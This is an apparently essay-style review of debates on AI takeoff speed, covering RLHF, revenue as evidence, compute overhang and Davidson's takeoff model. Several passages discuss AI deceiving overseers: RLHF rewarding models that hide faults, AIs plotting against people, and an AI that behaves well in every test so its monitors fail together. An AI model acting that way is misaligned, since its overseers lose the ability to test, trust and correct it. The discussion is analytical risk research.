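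Christiano himself made a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train it to produce what the raters prefer. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that the more commercially useful RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway. The AI company Conjecture disagreed in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which warns researchers not to assume that what is obvious to them is obvious to everyone. Chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step, took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon. If a simple technique that improves products can go unnoticed for that long, a safety method that doesn't increase sales could too.

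### Whether industry would solve the right problems

One commenter agreed that alignment problems would show up early in a slow takeoff but doubted that this would make the danger more obvious. RLHF rewards a model for outputs that look good to the raters, so it also rewards hiding whatever they would dislike. The systems that seem most successful will therefore be the ones whose training hid the most problems.

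However, people who use AI every day might notice that its aims are slightly off, as many noticed that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks. Small AI disasters would also get their attention. The commenter replied that companies fix the problems customers can see, as Facebook did when it moved away from clicks, but have no commercial reason to go further. An echo chamber is harder to notice from the inside. Outsiders can still point it out, but if most of the population shared one, hardly anyone would be left to object.

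This is a good reason to doubt that a slow takeoff will make the danger obvious. It is a weaker objection to Shlegeris's practical advice, because industry may well neglect problems that training hides.

#### Research that takes years

Another commenter argued that some work has to start early, however many people join later. If takeoff lasts N years and the necessary research takes N + 1, the research will be late even if N is large, and hiring more people can't always speed it up. The commenter added that good ideas can take decades to win acceptance, as evolution and plate tectonics did, and that every group with a supercomputer would need to understand and apply the principles of safe AI.

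Some discoveries are also much more useful if they come early. If somebody proved that AGI built with current methods can never be safe, governments would need to know before companies had built it. A company that has to ship a product next quarter is unlikely to fund a search for such a proof, so this work too is left to people worried about extinction.

#### Patches that don't carry over

Industry's fixes might not work on AGI. One commenter imagined a programmer who notices that a simulated self-driving car is gaming its performance measures, changes the measures and tries again. After 1,001 patches, the car behaves reasonably most of the time. A patch that makes the car look at street signs wouldn't help align an AGI, and the commenter thought the general strategy of patching until things work wouldn't help much either.

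Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a 2025 exchange with Shlegeris. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. What its owners learn while it is a baby may not apply once it can burn the city down. He argued that it makes no difference whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, because its owners must eventually rely on a method they could test only when it was too weak to kill them.

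Shlegeris agreed that testing can't remove all the risk but saw no reason to think the method would probably fail. He distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they could win. If they start plotting long before they could win, researchers can study the problem in weak AIs and see which remedies work. If they start long after they could win, researchers will have AIs more capable than themselves that aren't plotting, and can use them to help with alignment. The problem is harder when the two levels are close together, and a fast takeoff would make it worse by leaving little time between them.

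Yudkowsky answered with made-up numbers. Suppose two dozen things change between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs strong enough to do it. Researchers see early signs of twelve, imagine and test for another six, and miss the rest. If the six they missed cause a third of their solutions to fail, everyone dies. Another participant replied that safety measures should back each other up, so two-thirds of them working might be plenty. For example, if just one monitor caught the AI planning harm, its operators could switch the AI off. That is right if the measures fail independently. But an AI that can tell a test from a real opportunity could behave well in every test, and the measures that relied on those tests would then fail together.

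#### Research that others already do

One commenter also objected that, by most reasonable definitions, people who don't worry about extinction were already doing most alignment research in 2022. The total is far smaller if it includes only work that is likely to apply to superintelligence, or only work by people trying to prevent extinction. The commenter thought the second restriction made the claim circular. Nobody knows which work will apply to superintelligence, and the commenter thought AI safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss methods that look crude. If the commenter is right, the division of labour that Shlegeris associated with a slow takeoff had already begun, and people who expect a fast takeoff also need to check what others are doing.

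### Whether a slow takeoff is safer

People who worked on AI risk generally assumed that a slow takeoff would be safer. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord had given reasons in an earlier essay for the Global Priorities Project. Safety researchers don't yet know what form AGI will take, and a clearer view could make their work several times as valuable. In a slow takeoff, public concern about AI might match or exceed concern about climate change, and this could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work. Several groups would probably have AGI, so the balance of power would change less and the world would depend less on any one system behaving well.

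Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should push for a slow takeoff whenever they have a chance to influence its speed, but that technical researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one, because fewer others would be working on it and each extra person would matter more. The numbers can favour this even if a fast takeoff is less likely. Suppose it has a one-in-three chance, roughly Christiano's estimate, and that an extra researcher does ten times as much good there as in a slow takeoff:

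fast: 1/3 × 10 ≈ 3.3

slow: 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.67

Preparing for a fast takeoff then does five times as much expected good. But the factor of ten is invented, and it would be smaller for researchers who follow Shlegeris's advice to pick problems that industry will neglect, because they wouldn't be duplicating industry's work.

A 2020 essay expressed more doubt about slow takeoff but still favoured it. If AI changes the world a great deal before it becomes dangerous, today's institutions and policies may be irrelevant by then. Mass unemployment could cause unrest, for example, as youth unemployment may have done in the Arab Spring. The essay therefore favoured foundational work, and people who have thought about the problems in advance, over plans that depend on a particular organisation surviving.

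People might also get used to the risk. Each year without a catastrophe could make the warnings sound more alarmist, while society came to depend on AI too heavily to give it up. According to the essay, this was more plausible than AI coming to resemble nuclear power, which everybody knows needs extensive safety measures. Physicists checked beforehand whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere and whether CERN's particle collider could destroy the world. Both projects had a clear moment of danger, but a slow takeoff might not, so researchers could take each small step without a proper check. Even if each step carried only a 2% chance of catastrophe, ten steps would carry a combined chance of about 18%.

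Believing in gradual progress could make people careless. Another writer imagined a company called OpenSoft, whose new model is obviously valuable but still makes silly mistakes. In the scenario, MIRI warns that the model may already be deceiving its makers and may be able to take over the world. People at OpenSoft reply that sudden jumps are unlikely and that AI hasn't yet made massive profits. If Kokotajlo is right that dangerous abilities can come before economic growth, the lack of massive profits is no reason to think the model is safe.

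The 2020 essay still argued that engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a danger in time, because each new system resembles one they already understand. A slow takeoff also gives outsiders more time to notice an unsafe project and stop it. Both advantages depend on institutions being competent enough to use the time.

### Whether to hurry now for a slower takeoff later

According to Altman's statement, many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) reconstructs the case for this, although neither of its two writers fully accepted it. The case depends on four claims: that a slow takeoff without sudden jumps is safer, that such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, and that people can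 get through such a takeoff safely.

The reason to avoid jumps, and not just seek more time, is that developers may have to use each generation of AI to align the next, such as GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This is more likely to work if the two are similar.

#### Does a shorter timeline make takeoff slower?

Part of the argument is that companies could coordinate more easily in 2023 than they would later, because there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all of them Western, and most said they took the risks seriously. *Are short timelines actually bad?* (2023) adds that China might have had a bigger role if the boom in language models had come ten years later. Even so, its author leaned against speeding up AI at the time.

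The other part concerns *compute overhang*, which is existing computing power that nobody is yet using for AI. If a lot of it has built up when someone finds a better method, AI can improve very suddenly. Using it as it becomes available should prevent this, whereas a ban on large training runs could make the overhang bigger. One reader found this puzzling, because companies in 2023 could still greatly increase the computing power they used. If AGI came very soon, it would come while the overhang was still large.

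Two other analyses cast further doubt on the link. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that if investment hasn't reached its maximum before takeoff starts, which is likely on short timelines, investing more makes takeoff significantly faster. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, Forethought expects AI to advance more slowly after automating AI research if that happens in 2045 than if it happens much sooner.

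*Gradual take off implies shorter timelines* seems to contradict Forethought, but both can be right. It argues that for any given difficulty of building AGI, a gradual takeoff implies an earlier AGI, presumably because useful weak AI speeds up the research. But nobody knows how hard AGI is, and if it is hard, both a late arrival and a gradual takeoff may be more likely. Invented dates show how this works:

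| | AGI date if takeoff is gradual | AGI date if takeoff is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy | 2028 | 2030 |
| AGI is hard | 2045 | 2050 |

A gradual takeoff brings AGI forward in both rows. But suppose the rows are equally likely, and takeoff has an 80% chance of being sudden if AGI is easy and an 80% chance of being gradual if AGI is hard. The average date is then about 2042 for gradual takeoffs and 2034 for sudden ones, so short timelines would be a sign of a fast takeoff.

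Neither pattern shows that a company can slow takeoff by hurrying. One commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so companies can accelerate but can't choose a slow takeoff. Another defended acceleration as a gamble over two possible scenarios. In this commenter's example, if takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, accelerating cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, it raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If both scenarios are equally likely, accelerating raises the overall chance from 3% to 25%. That gain comes from the assumed jump from 5% to 50%, which is the point in dispute.

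#### Is a year later worth more than a year now?

Researchers can do experiments on powerful AI only once it exists, and regulators usually respond to problems they can see. Christiano thought that time close to the danger was significantly more valuable for these reasons, and put rough numbers on the trade. Suppose an advance makes today's AI as good as next year's would have been. Investment, hardware and training people take time anyway, so AGI might arrive only half a year sooner. The world loses one year now and gets half a year back later:

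net gain = ½ × value of a later year − value of a year now

Losing a year early to gain half a year later breaks even if the later time is twice as valuable. A reader of the case for short timelines thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make this an excellent trade. Christiano, more cautious, thought that faster progress had probably been good until around the time of GPT-3 and bad since then, though less bad than it looks to people who ignore the half-year gained later.

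Very preliminary work at AI Impacts gave a reason to doubt that time lost to an early advance is regained later. In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance didn't seem to affect the rate of later progress. Conjecture objected that removing an overhang means finding new abilities sooner, which people worried about AI should want to avoid. It also argued that small advances compound into much earlier danger. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied in the comments on Conjecture's essay that advances don't compound this way under steady exponential growth. If AI's capability doubles every year, doubling it overnight brings every later milestone forward by one year, whether the jump happens now or in ten years.

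Scott Alexander doubted that developing AI faster was worth the time it took away from safety work. Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander thought the site had probably overreacted. Leads in AI had also been short, which weakens the argument that a careful company should build up a lead now and use it for safety work just before AI becomes dangerous. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and several competitors had comparable models within months of OpenAI's own breakthroughs. The alignment researchers Alexander spoke to already had plenty of work to do on existing AIs. A reviewer of Altman's draft similarly estimated that if AI stopped advancing immediately, there would still be many years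 of alignment work to do.

#### Could people use the time safely?

The optimistic case is that leading companies will slow down together once tests reveal dangerous abilities, and that AI will help with alignment in the meantime. Checking alignment research should be much easier than doing it, so humans could supervise AI assistants that are better researchers than they are. If today's assistants are safe, they can help build slightly better ones, and so on.

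One commenter doubted that checking would stay easy, because examiners can't tell how clever an AI is once it is cleverer than they are, and it may behave differently if it notices it is being tested. The commenter also doubted that a narrow assistant could supervise a general system, since questions about medicine, for example, quickly involve chemistry and physics.

Alexander's main worry was that so much has to go right later. Companies that race now must start acting very responsibly when the stakes rise, and governments must respond sensibly to a crisis. OpenAI didn't seem to be giving anyone time to adjust. A company that wanted gradual change would wait until society and researchers had absorbed one system before releasing the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

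### What each takeoff speed implies for safety work

The slow column assumes that AI's early impact leads industry to work on alignment. But if AI products sell well and their faults stay hidden, a takeoff could be slow by Christiano's output test without industry doing that work.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the work | People worried about extinction | Industry, while people worried about extinction fill the gaps |
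| When | Before AGI, with little more warning than today | Mostly during takeoff, except for research that takes many years |
| On which systems | AI far weaker than the dangerous kind, or theory alone | Commercial AI that gets steadily closer to the dangerous kind |
| Best use of effort now | Solving the technical problem itself | Finding what industry will neglect, including faults that training hides |

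## 2023: What AI revenue says about takeoff, and whether AGI is the right target

Shlegeris's advice depends on how important AI becomes before AGI arrives. Christiano's output test can detect this only after AI has changed the growth of the whole world economy. In 2023 Christiano proposed tracking AI revenue, which should give an earlier signal. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how a future AI might work like the human brain, disagreed. Their debate moved from revenue to whether AGI is the right target for risk work.

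### What a billion dollars would show

Christiano assumed that most people in AI safety expect growth to become explosive eventually but disagree about how much AI will matter before then. If takeoff is slow, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes, and automating the rest of the economy will look like a continuation of that trend. If takeoff is fast, they will earn less before then. Believers in fast takeoff hadn't said how much less, so Christiano supplied a range from $10 million a year, about what ten people in a basement might make, to $10 trillion, just short of what the slow view predicts.

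He guessed that the big general-purpose AI systems would earn around $1 billion in 2023 and reach $10 billion in two or three years, if not sooner. (By 2026, AI companies were earning far more than that.) He thought existing technology could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year even if it never improved and no regulations changed.

AI revenue must grow tenfold six times to go from $10 million to $10 trillion. Suppose someone who believes in fast takeoff thinks explosive growth is equally likely to begin during any of these steps. By the time revenue reaches $1 billion, two steps have passed without an explosion. That had only a two-thirds chance under the fast view but was almost certain under the slow view, so the evidence favours slow takeoff by a factor of 1 ÷ (2/3), or 3/2. At $100 billion, four steps have passed without an explosion, which had a one-third chance under the fast view,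 so the factor is 3.

Christiano's one-third chance of a fast takeoff, as reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, can serve as a starting point. It amounts to odds of 2 to 1 in favour of slow. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × factor

At $1 billion, the odds become 2 × 3/2 = 3 to 1, so the chance of a fast takeoff falls to 25%. At $100 billion they become 2 × 3 = 6 to 1, and the chance falls to about 14%. (The 3 replaces the 3/2 and isn't applied on top of it.)

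Later in the exchange, Christiano allowed that the range could run up to $100 trillion, which was about the size of the world economy. Strictly speaking, he said, nothing below that rules out a fast takeoff. The higher ceiling adds a seventh step and weakens each update a little:

| AI revenue per year | Chance of fast takeoff, $10 trillion ceiling | Chance of fast takeoff, $100 trillion ceiling |
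|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 33% | 33% |
| $1 billion | 25% | 26% |
| $10 billion | 20% | 22% |
| $100 billion | 14% | 18% |
| $1 trillion | 8% | 13% |

Christiano gave the factors but not these percentages, which depend on the starting point. His one-third estimate was reported in 2022 and concerned the output test, so it may already have accounted for some of AI's commercial success. Revenue is also awkward to measure. A company that uses its own AI to improve its own products may record no sale, so Christiano thought spending on AI might be a more reliable measure.

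Christiano accepted that until a fast takeoff happens, evidence of this kind can only count against it. If Alice thinks the world will end at noon and Bob thinks it will end at some random moment before noon, Bob's theory becomes slightly less likely with every minute that the world doesn't end. But it bothered Christiano that believers in fast takeoff, particularly Yudkowsky, weren't acknowledging the absence of an explosion so far as evidence against their view.

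Another participant put the argument differently. Yudkowsky thought AGI might have arrived by now, and Christiano didn't. Since it hasn't, the participant said, everyone should shift towards Christiano by a factor of about 1.5, but also towards people who think AGI is impossible. This seems right, and it limits what the table can show, because a billion dollars of revenue is what one would expect if AI were an ordinary successful technology that never led to explosive growth of any kind.

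### Byrnes's objection and Christiano's answer

Byrnes replied that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, weren't an early form of AGI, and that no early form of AGI existed yet, so his belief in fast takeoff implied nothing about how well LLMs would sell. He compared this belief to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. He thought it would be silly to take the law as a prediction that the half-life is somewhere between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, and then to trust the law less once somebody had measured it. A physicist would work out the half-life from other things she knew, and Byrnes would likewise forecast LLM revenue from what the systems could do and how big the markets were.

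Christiano answered that Byrnes could believe whatever he liked about AGI, so long as he didn't draw conclusions from it about takeoff. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that AI weaker than AGI won't transform the world before AGI arrives.
2. As weaker AI has more and more impact, that prediction becomes less likely to be true, and so does fast takeoff.
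3. If weaker AI does transform the world first, takeoff is slow.
4. In that case, probably, "AGI isn't the relevant thing for our work on mitigating AI risk".

#### Two meanings of fast takeoff

Step 1 is true by definition if "fast" means what Christiano meant, that AI has comparatively little effect until shortly before explosive change. Byrnes instead called a takeoff fast if less than two years pass between when it becomes common knowledge roughly how AGI algorithms could work and the "singularity", when change becomes explosive. A takeoff can be fast in this sense no matter how much money other kinds of AI have already made.

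For example, suppose LLMs double world output over four years. Someone then discovers a quite different algorithm, which leads to superintelligence eighteen months after the idea becomes widely known. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff and Byrnes would call it a fast one. The comparison with tritium holds only for Byrnes's definition, so on this step they were partly talking past each other, as Byrnes suspected at one point.

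#### Where revenue starts to count

Byrnes also thought that $1 billion was too easy a test. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using AltaVista's Babel Fish in the 1990s, even though it was terrible. Nobody sensible would have predicted that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion. Christiano's controversial prediction was $100 trillion, and reaching $1 billion did little to support it.

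If the fast view's range starts at $1 billion, as this objection holds, only four steps remain below $10 trillion. Revenue of $1 billion is then no evidence either way, and the chance of a fast takeoff stays at one third. Revenue of $100 billion rules out half the range, which doubles the odds against a fast takeoff to 4 to 1 and leaves a 20% chance instead of 14%. Byrnes's point therefore cancels the update Christiano wanted people to make in 2023, but not the ones that would follow if revenue kept growing.

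Christiano didn't think the early revenue had been so predictable. He said it wasn't obvious in advance that a system trained to imitate people's writing could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers, and he saw the revenue as a rough measure of how general such systems had become. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by what LLMs could do, himself included, should change their mind, but he didn't see what else there was to learn from the sales figures. He was mostly surprised that LLMs earned so little, because the information technology industry took in over $1 trillion a year.

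Someone else defended Yudkowsky on different grounds, arguing that he divides thinking into a weak kind that never becomes fully general and a strong kind that does. On this view, he might be surprised by how much money the weak kind can make and still have no reason to doubt the division. He would change his mind only if he saw an LLM produce something that requires the strong kind.

Christiano had seen only vague accounts of the division, and asked for a description of the tasks that LLMs couldn't do. Without one, people could look at each new achievement after the fact and decide that it wasn't real thinking, and he thought they could keep this up "through the end of days, if you are shameless enough". This seems to me his fairest complaint.

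If nobody says in advance what weak thinking can't do, then nothing short of AGI could ever count against the division.

The two sides also disagreed about how much it matters when evidence shifts the odds by a factor of two or three. Somebody who is 99.9% sure of fast takeoff will still be 99.7% sure after the odds shift against it by a factor of three, and may reasonably carry on as before. Christiano replied that ten shifts by a factor of two are enough to bring 99.9% down to 50%, so people can't keep ignoring a couple of them every few years. In 2025, another researcher put the evidence from massive investment in AI at about two to one in favour of a slower takeoff, and agreed that this makes little difference to anyone who started out very confident.

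#### AI that matters as much as the internet

Byrnes conceded that his concept of AGI would matter less if weaker AI transformed the world as much as farming or industry had. But he didn't expect that from anything resembling the LLMs of 2023, and he offered a counterexample to the last two steps of the argument. In it, AI short of AGI becomes as important as the internet, the car or the printing press, and then levels off. By everyday standards it has transformed the world. Yet Byrnes thought that people trying to make AGI go well would be doing mostly the same things if the internet had never existed.

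He could think of two reasons to care whether takeoff is slow. If it is, early, small failures might resemble the later catastrophic ones closely enough to learn from, or AGI might arrive in a world so changed that today's plans no longer make sense. LLMs could match the internet without either being true.

Christiano accepted that this was possible, but asked where the levelling off would happen. If Byrnes was sure it would come between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, Christiano wanted to know why the lower figure was possible and the higher one impossible. They also disagreed about the comparison with the internet, because Byrnes credited it with more than $10 trillion of economic impact and Christiano thought that was too high.

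The counterexample works if "transform" is read loosely. It doesn't apply to the case Christiano cared about most, in which weaker AI has far more impact than the internet did, but a bigger version of it might. Suppose LLMs double world output in four years and stay safe, and then a different kind of AI appears that isn't safe. Takeoff would have been slow by Christiano's test, but the new AI would still be the one that could kill everyone. Step 4 would then fail, unless the LLMs had changed the problem in the meantime, perhaps by working out how to align the new AI or by giving governments practice at controlling AI.

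Revenue therefore can't support Christiano's conclusion without a separate reason to think that the dangerous AI will be a continuation of the AI that transformed the economy. If it will be, researchers can study the danger in commercial systems, and there is little point in waiting for something called AGI. Otherwise, AGI is still the thing to prepare for, even in a world that has become very rich.

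AGI could also be the wrong target for a reason unrelated to revenue. In a comment under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, an essay from the same year, Byrnes wrote that he had recently become less sure whether LLMs could fall short of the best possible AI and still be powerful enough to overthrow humanity. He didn't expect this, but he wasn't confident enough to discourage anyone from preparing for it. An LLM like that would be a deadly pre-AGI system even if it had never earned much money.

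One participant in the revenue exchange wanted a different target from AGI. He credited Christiano with predicting that AI would noticeably change the world before AGI, and Yudkowsky with seeing how quickly a self-improving AI might get out of control. He thought the important question now was how to predict, detect and stop runaway self-improvement. That question has the advantage of applying whether or not anyone would call the AI an AGI.

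#### AGI that comes too soon

Christiano granted one exception. If someone had reasons unrelated to existing products to think AGI was very close, they could expect a fast takeoff without claiming anything about the limits of LLMs, because weaker AI wouldn't have time to become important, however useful it was. He said that if Byrnes expected brain-like AGI within ten years, most of their disagreement would be about that timeline.

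Christiano's own revenue guesses show why ten years is about the right dividing line. He expected revenue to go from $1 billion to $10 billion in two or three years. Getting from $1 billion to $10 trillion takes four such steps:

4 × 2 years = 8 years

4 × 3 years = 12 years

If growth continued at that pace, weaker AI would reach $10 trillion a year in revenue between 2031 and 2035. AGI would come long before that if it arrived in 2028, and long after it if it arrived in 2045, unless something had stopped the growth.

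Another participant thought this was closer to Yudkowsky's real position, which he read as compatible with weak AI being useful. Revenue from weak AI could grow at any speed, but AGI would probably arrive before that revenue reached $10 trillion. A third person added that there might not be time for much economic impact after AGI either, if AI advanced quickly enough from there to superintelligence.

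The exception keeps fast takeoff plausible, but it makes revenue almost useless for judging how near AGI is. In 2025 Byrnes wrote that the new kind of AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or roughly 2030 to 2050, and he could rely on the exception only for the early part of that range. For the later part, his view holds only if LLMs either stop short of transforming the world or transform it without changing the AGI problem.

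### The AI that Byrnes expects instead

Byrnes thinks of AGI as being able to figure out how to do things it doesn't already know how to do, while some people think of it as knowing how to do many things. In the 2023 exchange, he said LLMs were very good at recombining concepts from their training data, but much worse at inventing useful new concepts and permanently learning them, or at noticing contradictions in their beliefs and permanently fixing them. He thought they could do a little of this, but would soon go wrong if they tried to do it repeatedly.

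Byrnes expected some future AI to manage it reliably and to keep figuring things out, somewhat as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, kept improving at board games by playing against itself. Until then, he expected LLMs mainly to assist clever people, not replace them. He kept some of his reasons to himself because, if they were right, publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. That is understandable, but it leaves readers with less to check, and Christiano had asked for the kind of detail Byrnes left out.

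One reader replied that a large enough neural network can compute any function, including whatever the brain computes, so scaling up LLMs must eventually reach AGI. This implies that a suitable network exists, but not that training on text will find it in a reasonable amount of time. The same reader suggested combining both views by having an LLM read the neuroscience literature, work out which of the brain's tricks it lacks and add them to itself.

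#### What it means for policy

Byrnes's *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) argues that people who expect LLMs to fall short have no reason to relax about AI risk. Ten or twenty years is long enough for researchers to invent a new technique and scale it up, and the case for worrying about AI is much older than LLMs.

The essay also shows that the choice of target has practical consequences. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Byrnes thought a pause would probably help if transformative AI was going to be a scaled-up LLM, but would probably do harm otherwise, because researchers who couldn't train bigger models would spend more time looking for better algorithms. He would rather have persuaded them to stop publishing the relevant ideas, though he didn't expect that to cause much delay.

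In June 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that he stood by the essay but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines are still improving, with Stockfish 18 easily beating Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 17 easily beating Stockfish 16, but that none of them is going to take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things and always be bad at others that matter more.

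This position is clearer, but it is harder to test with revenue data. A plateau would have stopped revenue growth, which was the one early observation that could have favoured Byrnes over Christiano. If LLMs can improve indefinitely and still lack something essential, revenue can keep rising too, so testing the position requires specifying what they lack.

#### From irrelevant to superintelligent in two years

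In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes noted that existing AI couldn't write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help, and predicted that LLMs never would. Humans can, so some algorithm must be capable of it. He thinks the ability comes from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and people with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets.

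He expects the AI version to need surprisingly little hardware. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that went into an LLM in 2022. He thinks that once the new approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of work. It would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years.

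In terms of Bostrom's ratio, Byrnes expects low recalcitrance. People who expect LLMs to lead to a fast takeoff usually think AI will get harder to improve, but effort from AI researchers will grow even faster. Byrnes thinks the right kind of AI will be easy to improve, so takeoff could be sharp even if AI did nothing to speed up its own development.

The essay also gives a reason why this AI wouldn't earn much before it became dangerous. LLMs become useful quickly because they imitate what people have written. The new AI would have to learn from nothing, and until it could do things that LLMs couldn't, hardly anyone would pay for it or even notice it. By then it would be nearly superintelligent. Byrnes doubts that its developers would get as far as releasing it, and he rejects Christiano's four-year doubling. He expects superintelligence to arrive in a world that has better and cheaper LLMs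 but is otherwise not wildly different from today's.

#### Why nobody has found it yet

Christiano would naturally reply that if such a profitable idea existed, someone would have found it. Byrnes admits that overlooked breakthroughs of this sort are rare, but lists a few, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He argues that an idea can be hard to find without being complicated, since many proofs look elegant once someone has discovered them.

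A comment under *Foom & Doom 1* revives Christiano's argument that a worse version comes first. Early versions of the brain-like algorithm would be inefficient, so the first useful ones would run on huge clusters of chips. Developers could also combine them with LLMs and train them partly by imitation. The commenter expected somebody to have automated large parts of AI research on a much bigger machine more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. LLMs also have a simple core, explainable in about thirty pages, but still took years of work to reach their current state.

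The commenter estimated from AlphaZero's record at Go that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If Byrnes is right that human-level AI needs only one gaming card, the jump would take at most 300 cards, which a small company could buy. If the first human-level version is a thousand times less efficient, as the commenter thought plausible, it could take 300,000 cards, and only a few organisations could attempt it. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is therefore about how inefficient the first working version will be.

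Byrnes answers that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck, something that lets the new AI do impressive work but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of effort. He can't see what that would be. The commenter suggests efficiency, which took LLM developers years to improve. In July 2026 Byrnes added that the long run of efficiency gains in LLMs came from their dependence on data and computing power, and that brain-like AI wouldn't share it, though nobody can check this until someone builds such an AI.

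#### What would be left to do

If Byrnes is right, AGI is the right target, as long as the work addresses the right kind of AGI. Watching the big data centres would help only a little, because tens of thousands of groups around the world could train the new AI. Researchers also couldn't count on it to help with alignment, because by the time it was clever enough to contribute, turning it into a superintelligence would be much easier than solving alignment. Byrnes concludes that people need to work out alignment methods and ways to test such an AI safely while it still looks like an academic curiosity.

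LLMs might also invent the new AI themselves, though Byrnes doubts it. In 2026 he still expected them to help only as programming tools and online archives of papers do, even with far more of the trial-and-error training that developers had added since 2023. He also thinks it matters little for alignment who invents the new AI, since it will be equally dangerous either way. But it would matter for Christiano's argument, because the LLMs doing the inventing would be pre-AGI systems inside companies, where somebody could monitor, slow down or redirect them. Risk work would then have good reason to start with those LLMs.

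## 2023–2025: Models that count the work done by AI before AGI

If pre-AGI systems help build their successors, the amount of help they give affects both when AGI arrives and how long takeoff lasts. Christiano and Byrnes argued about such systems without estimating how much work the systems would do. Tom Davidson tried to estimate this in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, using economists' methods for modeling growth and automation. Many of the inputs were guesses, and several are now out of date. But the model broke one large disagreement into smaller ones about particular quantities, and people could update their estimates of these quantities as better evidence came in.

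### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Davidson's takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate 100%. A cognitive task is anything that people do with their brains or could do remotely, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical repair. Each task is weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from reorganising their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

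The end of this takeoff is roughly AGI, which Davidson defines as AI that can perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The start is far below AGI, but automating a fifth of workers' tasks would still be worth about $10 trillion a year, since the world economy produced about $100 trillion a year and paid about half of that to workers. Davidson calls the 20% figure fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% it might already have transformed the world.

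#### How wide the gap is

The model ranks AI systems by the *effective compute* that went into training them, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For the largest training run at any time,

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could do 20% of tasks, though he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

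The evidence for the size of the gap was thin. OpenAI had used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 90,000-fold. Comparisons of human brains suggest a much smaller gap. People with 10% bigger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, and if each further 10% added another 5 points, a brain ten times as big would score about 120 points higher. That might be enough to cross the gap, and would take only 10 to 100 times as much training computation.

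However, the comparison with brains treats intelligence as a single scale. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so it could automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive work while still being very bad at the rest, which would make the gap wide. But the gap could also be narrow, because jobs are hard to split up. If a company has to reorganise everything before AI can do a fifth of a job, AI that can do the whole job may not be much harder to build.

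#### How fast AI crosses it

A 10,000-fold gap is four tenfold steps. Davidson estimated that growing human investment alone would cover about half a step a year:

4 steps ÷ 0.5 steps a year = 8 years

A fuller simulation that included more of the obstacles to spending money quickly gave a takeoff of about 12 years. Adding the work done by AI cut this to about five years. Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs, and the median takeoff was about three years. The median was below five years partly because many runs had a smaller gap, and partly because AI research might be easier to automate than other work. Takeoff took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth.

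Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of AGI unless people deliberately slowed down. His three-year takeoff covers the period before AGI, which Bostrom's definition leaves out.

### How pre-AGI systems bring AGI closer

Suppose AI automates half the tasks in a research project. The researchers can then spend all their time on the other half, so they get through twice as much. In general, if AI automates a share *x* of the tasks,

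minimum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)

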